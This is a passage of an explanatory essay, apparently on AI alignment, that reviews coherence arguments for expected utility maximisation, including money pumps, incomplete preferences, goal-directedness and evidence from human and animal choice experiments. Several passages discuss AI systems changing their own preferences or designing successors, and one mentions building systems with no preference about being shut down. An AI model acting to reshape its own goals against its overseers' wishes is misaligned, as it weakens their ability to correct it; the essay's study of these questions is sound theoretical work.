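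A similar scheme works against some agents that violate independence. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a coin flip between Y and Z to a coin flip between X and Z. The agent starts with a ticket that yields X on heads and Z on tails, and pays a penny to replace X with Y on the ticket. If the coin then lands heads, the agent pays another penny to trade Y for X. Either way, it ends up with what the original ticket would have given it, minus one penny on tails or two on heads. An agent that looked ahead would refuse the first trade, so philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps for agents that know all the offers in advance.

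Bales divides the argument into three premises. The first, Exploitability, is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms can be money-pumped. The second, Avoidance, is that advanced AI won't be open to money pumps, because accepting sure losses is incompetent, developers and AI systems themselves will put great effort into making it competent, and competition will favour competence. The third, Informativeness, is that knowing a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. Bales argues that all three are false as stated, although weaker versions may be true.

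### Paying a penny to avoid any risk

Exploitability fails most clearly for continuity, since nobody has produced a money pump for it. The closest thing is a case involving an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but always takes B over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Perhaps C is a disaster. Let A− be the same as A but with a penny less, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. By transitivity,

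A− ≻ B ≻ pA + (1 − p)C for every p below 1

An agent that faces a 10% risk of C will therefore pay a penny to get A− instead. It will pay the same penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.01% or one in a trillion. A maximiser that considered C as bad as losing £1 million would stop paying when the risk fell below one in 100 million.

Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation", because the agent's penny removes a real risk and so the agent doesn't suffer a sure loss. He also doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid it. A system built to promote wellbeing might assign infinite negative value to the suffering of infinitely many people, and would then pay to reduce the chance of it, however slightly. A swindler could promise the system infinite value in return for £100, but it would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

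An agent that violates only continuity can still rank everything. Mathematicians have described such preferences with several utilities in strict order of priority, where the agent uses a lower one only to break ties. For example, a heating controller might first minimise the chance of cutting off the neighbours, and consider warmth only when choosing between options where that chance was equal. It would have one consistent evaluation of every situation, but no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

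### Options that an agent cannot rank

An agent that will choose something whenever it has to may still have incomplete preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), points out that an agent may have no preference between two options because it is indifferent, or because it doesn't rank them at all.

Making one option slightly better shows whether someone is indifferent between two options or unable to rank them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it by giving unranked options the same number. The album would need the same number as both the egg alone and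 the egg with a dollar, so those two would also have the same number, even though the agent prefers the egg with the dollar.

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but doesn't rank B against either. It starts with A. If a trader offers B in exchange, the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A to B. If the trader then offers A− for B, the agent may accept again, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. An agent that accepts both trades has lost a dollar for nothing, and this can happen even if it knew about both offers from the beginning.

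However, these preferences only permit the loss, whereas the fruit cycle compels each trade. The agent can protect itself by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for the album, it refuses to trade the album for A−. Thornley argues that this rule makes an agent immune to every money pump that targets incompleteness.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to take an option it likes less than another available one, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could force it to take the worse option only by forbidding B, because B is worse than A, and leaving C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. Both options would be worse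 than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, meant to force the agent to take the loss. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available to the agent, not on those it gave up earlier. To predict AI behaviour from this argument, we would have to assume that advanced systems ignore the options they have turned down. Thornley sees no reason to expect this, since a system with a memory can take them into account and benefits from doing so.

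Bales suspects that the pump for completeness does succeed if the aim is to predict behaviour rather than to establish how a system decides. He doesn't develop the point, but a single run lends it some support. An agent that swaps A for the album and then refuses the egg has acted exactly as a maximiser with a slight preference for albums would. Many runs can reveal a pattern that no maximiser of a single utility function over these items produces. Agents with the gap sometimes choose A over the album and sometimes the album over A. Their choices between the egg alone and the album also vary, yet they always take the egg with a dollar over the egg alone.

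### Do any theorems fill the gap?

Thornley's larger claim is that many writers rely on a theorem that doesn't exist. The theorem would say that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that is better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. Thornley goes through the theorems that people cite.

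| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit expected utility | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to bets it is sure to lose | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | Both losses and preferences |
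| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A defence of completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

Commenters disputed Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem. One called the title plainly wrong, because these are real theorems about agents that are coherent in some sense. The commenter argued that one could just as well say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since people can question their assumptions too. The commenter also found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, useful system that lacks it and isn't obviously foolish. Thornley accepted that others might use the term more broadly, but replied that the argument about AI still needs a theorem that nobody had produced.

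*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) states the missing theorem as a precise conjecture and refutes it with a game. Someone has chosen a whole number in secret. You can refuse to play and get nothing, or name a number. You lose if you name the secret number and win otherwise. Refusing isn't dominated, because every number you could name might be the secret one. But refusing never maximises expected utility. Suppose a loss is a million times as bad as a win is good. There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, so some number has a probability of less than one in a billion. Naming that number has a higher expected utility than refusing.

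The counterexample depends on infinitely many possibilities, and the refuser resembles the agent that pays a penny to avoid any risk. One commenter objected that someone who refuses every good bet because they might lose is doing something wrong, even if their strategy isn't dominated. That may be right, but then avoiding dominated strategies is too weak a standard to imply expected utility maximization by itself.

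### What happens to the gaps over time

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends the result to agents that face uncertain events. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks one that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

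A remaining worry is that the rule gradually makes the agent act as if its preferences had no gaps. Suppose the agent swaps the egg and dollar for the album without realising that more offers are coming, and a trader then offers it the egg alone in exchange for the album. The rule makes it refuse, so it acts as if it preferred the album to the egg, although it has no such preference.

Petersen shows that this process has a limit. Suppose the options fall into n classes, and the agent can compare options within a class but never across classes. For example, one class might be eggs with various sums of money, and another albums with various sums of money. However many offers the agent receives, it will still choose arbitrarily among at least n options. In this example, it could always still choose either the best egg package or the best album package.

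In the comments, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this isn't the protection people want. As he understands the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. This would defeat Thornley's practical purpose of building systems with no preference about whether people shut them down. Petersen's post compares such an agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary. The two positions are compatible, since Petersen is describing the agent's initial choice and Wentworth its behaviour afterwards.

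### A committee that needs unanimity

*The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and shows that a set of expected utilities, instead of a single one, represents preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms. The agent prefers one option to another only when every member of the set agrees. For example, one utility function could give the egg with a dollar 10, the egg alone 9 and the album 5, while another gives them 5, 4 and 10. Both rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone, but they disagree about how the album compares with either, so the agent has no preference between the album and either egg option. Nau's set is also convex, which means it contains every weighted average of its members.

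Wentworth had earlier suggested treating such an agent as a committee of utility maximisers, each of which can veto any trade. A financial market is one example. Trades happen only when both sides gain, so nobody can pump money out of the market as a whole, even though the market has no utility function of its own.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the committee would not last. The post has them share a pizza, with these utilities for each topping:

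| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Strangers offer John and David random pizzas in exchange for the one they have, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They can therefore fail to trade from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, which would leave both better off.

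The solution is a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can have each veto lapse only with a probability chosen to leave the overall chance of anchovy unchanged.

Suppose that without the contract they would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 30%, and that with it the figures are 20%, 40% and 40%. David's expected utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2 and John's from 1.9 to 2.0. After the contract takes effect, the pair have a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have an incentive to close them and become utility maximisers.

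Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the gain comes from a poor decision rule and not from the gaps. The committee judges each trade separately. It could instead compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence if another is at least as good for every member and better for someone. If it then knows that an offer of pepperoni will follow the offer of anchovy, it will take both trades without a contract. If it doesn't know, it never finds out what it missed and has no reason to reform itself.

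In the remaining case, which Wentworth and Lorell describe as realistic, a far-sighted designer or a training process shapes an agent that will later judge trades one at a time. Thornley accepts that the designer could gain by completing the agent's preferences, at least if some sequences of offers are more likely than others. Wentworth and Lorell list other difficulties, such as that the members may hold different beliefs about which offers are coming, or that someone may want a mushroom pizza only to trade it for sausage.

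Thornley also concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences has no evident reason to keep them. An agent that prefers x to y will usually resist having that preference reversed, because it would then choose y. An agent with no preference between x and y loses nothing, by its present standards, if it comes to prefer x. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore be safe from exploitation and still lose its preference gaps over time.

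### Would a competent system remove the weakness?

Even if there were a money pump for every axiom, advanced AI would have to be immune to all of them for the argument to succeed, and Bales doubts that the benefits of immunity would outweigh the drawbacks. He points to company boards, which decide by majority vote despite facing ruthless competition. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each of them can be consistent, yet the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

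An exploitable preference harms an agent only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Such a person can often exploit a perfectly consistent agent too, by lying to it or by understanding the stock market better. Removing cycles from an AI trader's preferences also takes effort that could go into teaching it about markets, which might save it more money.

The board is only suggestive evidence, since a chair who controls the order of votes can exploit its cycle. Bales's argument is also weaker for an AI system that trades with other programs thousands of times a day, because those programs could search for cycles with little computation. He allows for this in his weaker version of avoidance, according to which development will push AI systems towards approximate maximisation, most strongly in situations that they meet often and that carry a serious danger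 of exploitation.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The premise of informativeness faces a problem that came up earlier with the brick, which perfectly maximises a function that rewards doing what the brick does. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives the general construction. Take any policy, let h be the whole history so far and a the next action, and define

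U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores 1 at every step, and no other policy does as well. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Shah adds that such an agent could be intelligent, in the sense that it accurately predicts how its actions would change the world, as long as it never acted on those predictions.

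The same device accounts for apparent money pumps. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Perhaps it wants a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, in which case it paid for what it wanted. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this kind of cycle to a traveller paying to fly to Paris and then home. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them.

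The premises about exploitation and prediction therefore conflict. A money pump exists only if we have decided which outcomes count as the same. If outcomes are whole histories, the agent never returns to its starting point, so nobody can show that it lost something for nothing. If outcomes are things like holding an apple, the pump works, but we have then assumed that the agent cares about which fruit it has and not about the order in which the fruit arrived. Neither the theorem nor the pump can justify that assumption.

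Shah notes that the theorem has more content when outcomes are snapshots of the world. But there is no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be limited to snapshots. Snapshots leave out some of what people care about, since two worlds can look identical today even though someone broke a promise in one of them. Bales suggests looking for realistic restrictions, either by studying current AI techniques or by arguing that capable systems will tend to have simple utility functions. He acknowledges that this adds substantial assumptions about AI to an argument that was meant to require almost none.

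In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) proposes counting a system as goal-directed only if treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over can predict the twitching robot. A program that modelled the whole world and then selected the twitch with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate. A chess program, however, is easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

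This excludes Shah's degenerate utility functions, but efficiency depends partly on who is predicting. Shah replied that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. Another commenter said the test helps little with a new design, because to find out whether modelling the system as a maximiser predicts it well, we would have to work out how it behaves, which is what we wanted to know.

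### Do inconsistent systems become consistent?

Grace accepts Shah's logic but thinks it settles less than people suppose. Even if consistency rules out no behaviour, it can make some behaviour more likely. She also argues that looking consistent from outside isn't enough. Two couples might both be sitting in parked cars, the first because they enjoy it. In the second couple, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Only the second couple is likely to drive off once they resolve their conflict.

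Her example of an AI system with such a conflict is an assistant that signs its owner up for a gym. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 a week for a membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for evening access and morning classes they can't attend. This is worse than the original deal, which included daytime access and cost $52 a year less. If the assistant actually values gym access and money but weighs them differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change, even though we could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence.

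Grace sees three ways such a reason could have an effect. The system may reform itself, its makers may correct it or select a better version, or more consistent rivals may outcompete it. She expects reform to produce something close to the original system but less wasteful. For instance, a system that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen might settle on twelve, but it is unlikely to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. She concludes that greater consistency usually makes a system more effective at pursuing its goals, since a system that pushes for an outcome on some days and against it on others achieves little.

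She doesn't know how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts lists conditions a system would have to meet before it reformed itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention. It must respond by becoming consistent, rather than by concluding that losing money is fine because each trade was good. It must also be able to alter its own preferences.

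Wanting to reform may be the hardest condition to meet. Bales considers an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. A consistent successor must lack one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will spend resources to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C to A.

Reform can also fail. Grace describes a system that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally:

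Before: apples ≻ bananas ~ oranges ≻ pears ≻ apples

After: apples ≻ bananas ≻ oranges ~ pears ≻ apples

Here ~ means indifference. A trader who charges a penny for each swap to a strictly preferred option can take three pence per lap both before and after the repair. The system has fixed the conflict it noticed but created another between bananas and oranges. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful repairs but says she doesn't know.

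A system that examines the whole cycle can make a better repair by reversing one of its strict preferences, but the cycle doesn't determine which one. If the system reverses its preference for pears over apples, apples rank first. If it reverses its preference for apples over bananas, bananas and oranges tie for first. If it reverses its preference for oranges over pears, pears rank first. All three results are consistent, so a pressure towards consistency alone gives the system no reason to choose one over another.

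## How people and other animals pursue goals: accounts of agency and experiments

People and other animals are a test of the idea that competence pushes agents towards one consistent ranking. They pursue goals reliably, no engineer gave them a utility function, and natural selection has acted against wasting food and effort for hundreds of millions of years. If such pressure usually produced a single ranking, their behaviour should show it.

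### Steering by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives one of the simplest accounts of how a goal can guide behaviour. The system registers the gap between its present state and the goal, and that gap controls what it does next. Engineers call this negative feedback. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. A torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose in this sense, but a clock doesn't, because its hands don't move towards a final condition.

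Suppose a torpedo is 10 degrees off course and each correction removes half the error. The error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and the torpedo closes in on its target. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings to 15 degrees off on the other side, then to 22.5 degrees off on the original side, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such growing swings to those of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

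Feedback needs no probabilities or list of options. It can cope with unforeseen disturbances as long as its corrections still push in the right direction. Levine's thermostat fails this condition when it is wired to an air conditioner. Prediction lets an animal act on what is about to happen, so a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. But neither feedback nor prediction determines whether the cat should chase this mouse, look for another or go to sleep.

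### Good enough

Expected utility theory does answer that kind of question, but it requires the agent to do a lot of calculation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed a less demanding procedure that he later called satisficing.

In the simplest form of Simon's model, the agent treats every outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. It looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible results all fall within that set, and stops when it finds one. Simon tried something like this on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

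Simon's other example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller accepts an offer of $16,000, even if a later buyer would have paid $25,000. Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller prefers the higher price. He replied, in part, that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

In that situation, a maximiser can behave exactly as a satisficer would. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs the seller $1,250. A seller holding an offer of r gains on average (20,000 − r)² / 20,000 from one more offer, before the cost of waiting. At r = $15,000 the gain equals the cost, so the best policy is to accept the first offer of at least $15,000. We couldn't tell from one sale whether the seller was maximising or satisficing. Two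 offers on the same morning, of $16,000 and $25,000, would be more informative, because a seller who grades offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory would have no preference between them. Few real sellers are like that, and Simon presented the two-grade scale as an approximation that suits some situations.

### Plans that close off options

Simon's seller stops searching once a good offer arrives. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, explain why an agent should also avoid reopening questions it has settled. Deliberation takes time, during which the world may change. Someone who has planned to attend a meeting works out how to get there and ignores options that would make them miss it. The plan can leave the route undecided, but it has to fit with the person's other plans.

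Bratman and colleagues turned this theory of human planning into a design for artificial agents. A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans. An override lets a conflicting option through if it meets conditions set in advance, such as being far cheaper. Their example is Rosie, a robot that arrives with a replacement tube to fix a video display.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Which option is better? | Did the policy pay? |
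|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Turning it up, by a long way | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair, slightly | No, thinking cost more than it saved |
| The old tube is repairable but nearly worn out | Yes | Replacement, as planned | No |
| A spare of another kind, which is worse | No | The tube Rosie brought | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | The spare | No |
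| A slightly better spare, but comparing would displace important work | No | The spare | Yes |

In the last row, Rosie passes up an option that it would have preferred if it had compared the two. Bratman and colleagues don't consider this a fault in the design. Suppose Rosie comes across a spare tube on 100 jobs, comparing takes three minutes, and on ten of the jobs the spare would save 20 minutes. Comparing every time would take 300 minutes and save 200, so a robot that never compares would finish 100 minutes sooner, despite missing ten better options.

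An agent may also miss an opportunity because the option conflicts with its plan and isn't good enough to make it reconsider the plan. An experimenter can test this by letting Rosie learn about the better spare before it makes a plan. If this explanation is right, Rosie should then choose the spare.

### Values that depend on context

In these accounts the agent's goals are given. Shard theory, by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, is about how people acquire goals. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a researcher, describes a value as a learned influence on decisions, or "shard", that particular contexts activate. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come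 more readily in similar situations.

The process can start with reflexes. A baby that accidentally sips juice gets a sugar reward and becomes more likely to grab a juice pouch it can see. Once the baby can represent a pouch behind its back, learning also reinforces turning round. Later the child can plan, and its shards influence the plan in competing directions. Each shard has the most influence in situations like those in which it formed, so the weight a person gives to juice, friends or health depends on the situation.

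Some people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. A maximiser with fixed values for sweets and health would not need to, because it could walk down the aisle and buy nothing. Shard theory offers a natural explanation. The sight of sweets would strengthen the influence that favours them, so the shopper plans to avoid the aisle while that influence is weak. But a maximiser would also have reason to avoid the aisle if its utility function counted the effort of resisting temptation as a negative.

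In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared shard theory with research on learning. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences that may make values less tied to particular contexts. Someone who gives up meat after reading an argument about animals will usually refuse it in restaurants, at home and at weddings, without having been rewarded for refusing it in each place.

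Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. Organisms have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that rule out a harmful action before it can kill the animal. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Newer selectors work further ahead, so the sight of a thorn bush is enough to stop an animal before it feels pain. These mechanisms respond to different things on different timescales, and Heylighen says they never add up to a single utility.

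He considers the resulting inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature". A person eats without restraint when hungry and remembers wanting to lose weight when less hungry. An animal approaching something hears a twig crack, and fear takes over. Competing selectors also keep each other from going to extremes.

A single utility function can account for both examples. It can assign a meal more value when the agent is hungry, and an agent maximising it should also run after hearing a twig crack, because the sound changes its estimate of the danger. Stronger evidence against a single utility function would be a choice that changes when neither the agent's needs nor its information has changed.

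Like Grace, Heylighen thinks that no physical system can maximise utility exactly in realistic settings. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to consider some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, and real situations are less orderly than chess. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly everything, and its many values direct its attention to what is relevant.

But an agent can filter its options heavily and still judge the rest by a single standard. Chess programs beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves, and they judge each position by the prospect of winning. Heylighen would reply that rules of thumb for chess don't carry over to open-ended problems, where someone must decide afresh each time what is relevant. That makes a single standard harder to apply, but it doesn't show that a capable agent can't have one.

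### Goals as predictions

Another account, from theoretical neuroscience, treats an agent as an active predictor. Levine sets it out next to expected utility theory so that readers can translate between them. The agent has a goal distribution g, which gives a high probability to the observations it would like to receive. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), and the agent chooses a policy π with a low score on

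F(π) = Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ), summed over time steps t

The first sum is the surprise the agent expects. The second is the information it expects each observation xₜ to carry about the hidden state of the world, zₜ.

Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution, g, is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. It finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Suppose g gives a probability of 0.98 to feeling warm and 0.02 to feeling cold. With natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.02 for feeling warm and 3.91 for feeling cold. If the coat lowers the chance of feeling cold from 60% to 5%, it lowers the expected surprise from about 2.35 to 0.21.

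An expected utility maximiser with utilities of −0.02 and −3.91 would make the same choice for the same reason. Levine shows that, in general, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility if we ignore the information term and set the utility of each observation x to log g(x). An active predictor of this kind therefore has a single evaluation that covers every situation, which a creature made of shards lacks.

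The information term changes an active predictor's behaviour because the predictor values information directly, while a maximiser values it only for what it can do with it later. On the last night of its life, a maximiser that cares only about warmth chooses the warmer of two burrows. An active predictor might choose the colder one if it would learn more about the world by sleeping there. Levine describes this term as a substitute for planning that takes little computation. The term is also part of the standard answer to the old objection that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise would sit in a dark, quiet room.

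### Separating goals from habits

All these accounts can explain why a rat presses a lever that delivers food. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test of whether the rat presses because it wants the food. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet and gave them another kind for free. Then, away from the lever, they injected the rats with lithium chloride to make them ill, some after eating the pellets they had worked for and others after eating the free ones. Both groups developed an aversion, but only the first group became averse to the food that the lever produced.

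Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. If pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty. Without them, a rat would press less only if it combined two things it already knew: that the lever had produced those pellets and that it no longer wanted them. Rats with an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the others.

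Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less when the food lost its value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. This is a stricter meaning of "goal-directed" than the behavioural one, which would include the overtrained rats because they had been getting food very reliably. Their lever-pressing, at least, had come to resemble the behaviour of Grace's machine made of IF-THEN reflexes.

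The switch from goal-directed action to habit may be less general than textbooks once suggested. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that failed to produce it in people through longer training. Outcome-devaluation tests still show that an animal can evaluate the consequences of some of its actions and not others, and that equally good performance in training can hide the difference.

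### When a worse option changes the choice

A rat with habits could still have consistent preferences. Adding an option that should make no difference tests consistency more directly. If an agent values each option independently, a third option that is clearly worse than one of the first two shouldn't alter the choice between them. Random variation that follows the exponential rule described earlier wouldn't explain such a change either, because under that rule the third option is sometimes chosen but doesn't change how often the first two are chosen relative to each other.

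Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tried this in 2011 with *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled, brainless slime mould that avoids light. The moulds could crawl to a patch of 3% oatmeal in the dark or 5% oatmeal in the light, so each patch had one advantage. Adding a patch of 1% oatmeal, which was as dark as the 3% patch but had less food, made them favour the 3% patch more strongly. But their preferences were transitive when they chose between two patches at a time.

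Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt ran a similar test in the same year with *Temnothorax* ants, which prefer dark nests with small entrances. The ants chose between a darker nest and one with a smaller entrance. Ants tested alone changed their preference between the two when an inferior third nest was available, but whole colonies did not. A likely reason is that most scouts in a colony visit only one nest and recruit others more or less eagerly based on that nest alone, without comparing it with the alternatives. Bales's company board showed the reverse pattern, because it was inconsistent even though its members were consistent.

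### The Allais problem

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described the classic case in which people violate the independence axiom. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave a version of it to 72 people in a study published in 1979, using hypothetical choices with sums in Israeli pounds.

| | Option | Alternative | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 2,400 for certain (82%) |
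| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 33% chance of 2,500 (83%) |

The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both sides. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0. Preferring the certain 2,400 means that

U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500) + 0.66 × U(2,400), and so 0.34 × U(2,400) > 0.33 × U(2,500)

The majority preference in the second choice implies the opposite. No assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both preferences, and 61% of respondents made both majority choices.

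In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky presented people with arguments for and against the axiom, and many continued to violate it, so the pattern isn't simply a mistake that people correct once they notice it. This is relevant to whether inconsistent systems correct themselves, since these people understood the conflict and could have resolved it without losing anything. However, a review of many such experiments, published by Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues in 2022, found that the pattern was fragile and more common when the payoffs were large and hypothetical.

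### What the animal may be maximising

Biologists who study foraging have a strong reply to the animal experiments. In 2014 John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston used a mathematical model to show that an animal which maximises its rate of food gain can violate transitivity and respond to seemingly irrelevant options. This can happen because an option may disappear or a better one may return, and the options an animal sees now are evidence about what it will find later.

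In a simplified example, a bird can either spend all day at a berry bush and get 4 units of food, or visit a seed patch that yields 3 units in the morning and is empty by noon. It should go to the bush. A third patch, which yields 2 units in half a day and then runs out, is the worst of the three on its own. But if it is also available, the bird can eat seeds in the morning and visit the third patch in the afternoon, for 5 units in total, so it should start with the seeds.

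An experimenter who recorded only the bird's first visit would see its preference switch from the bush to the seeds because of an option it didn't choose. The inconsistency disappears if we describe the options as plans for the whole day, because the poor patch makes a new plan possible and the bird was maximising over these plans all along.

People can defend their choices in the Allais problem in a similar way. Getting nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 may feel worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was likely to fail. If these are different outcomes, it is a mistake to give them the same utility, as the calculation above does, and both majority choices can maximise expected utility.

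Enough redescription makes any behaviour consistent, as with the brick. The foraging models are less prone to this problem than the defence of the Allais choices, because they fix the quantity in advance, such as food per hour, and then derive what the animal should do, so their predictions can be wrong. For instance, if the bird's choice depends on having the poor patch available in the afternoon, the bird should return to the bush once it has learned that the patch always closes at noon. Applying the reply to slime moulds would take a similar experiment that varied what a poor, dark patch indicated about future food.

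Even where the reply succeeds, the animal may only be acting as if it maximised. A bird that followed a fixed rule of trying the seeds first whenever it saw a poor patch would do as well as one that added up the units, as long as conditions stayed the same. Heylighen gives the example of an animal that eats a sweet fruit that happens to be poisonous. Sweetness was a good guide on average, and natural selection removes only systematic mistakes.

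### From evolved creatures to trained machines

People farm, build bridges and run laboratories with a mixture of habits, settled plans and values that vary with context. They show that a system can carry out long and difficult projects without one consistent evaluation, unless we allow that evaluation to draw distinctions as fine as those in the Allais defence. This does not establish that a more capable system would be the same. Human brains evolved with slow neurons and a limited energy supply, and people have little control over how their values form, whereas engineers can retrain a machine whenever its inconsistency costs them money. People have also made some of their institutions more consistent than themselves, as when an insurer sets premiums by expected losses.

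Heylighen himself stresses how much language models differ from organisms. Organisms have to maintain themselves or die, so they evolved drives to survive and compete. Language models learned from human writing and from feedback that rewards useful answers. He argues that they therefore have no drive for survival or dominance of their own, but have absorbed the many, often conflicting, values in human text. His argument about language models is based on their training data, and it applies less clearly to the later stages of training, when developers reward a model for completing tasks.

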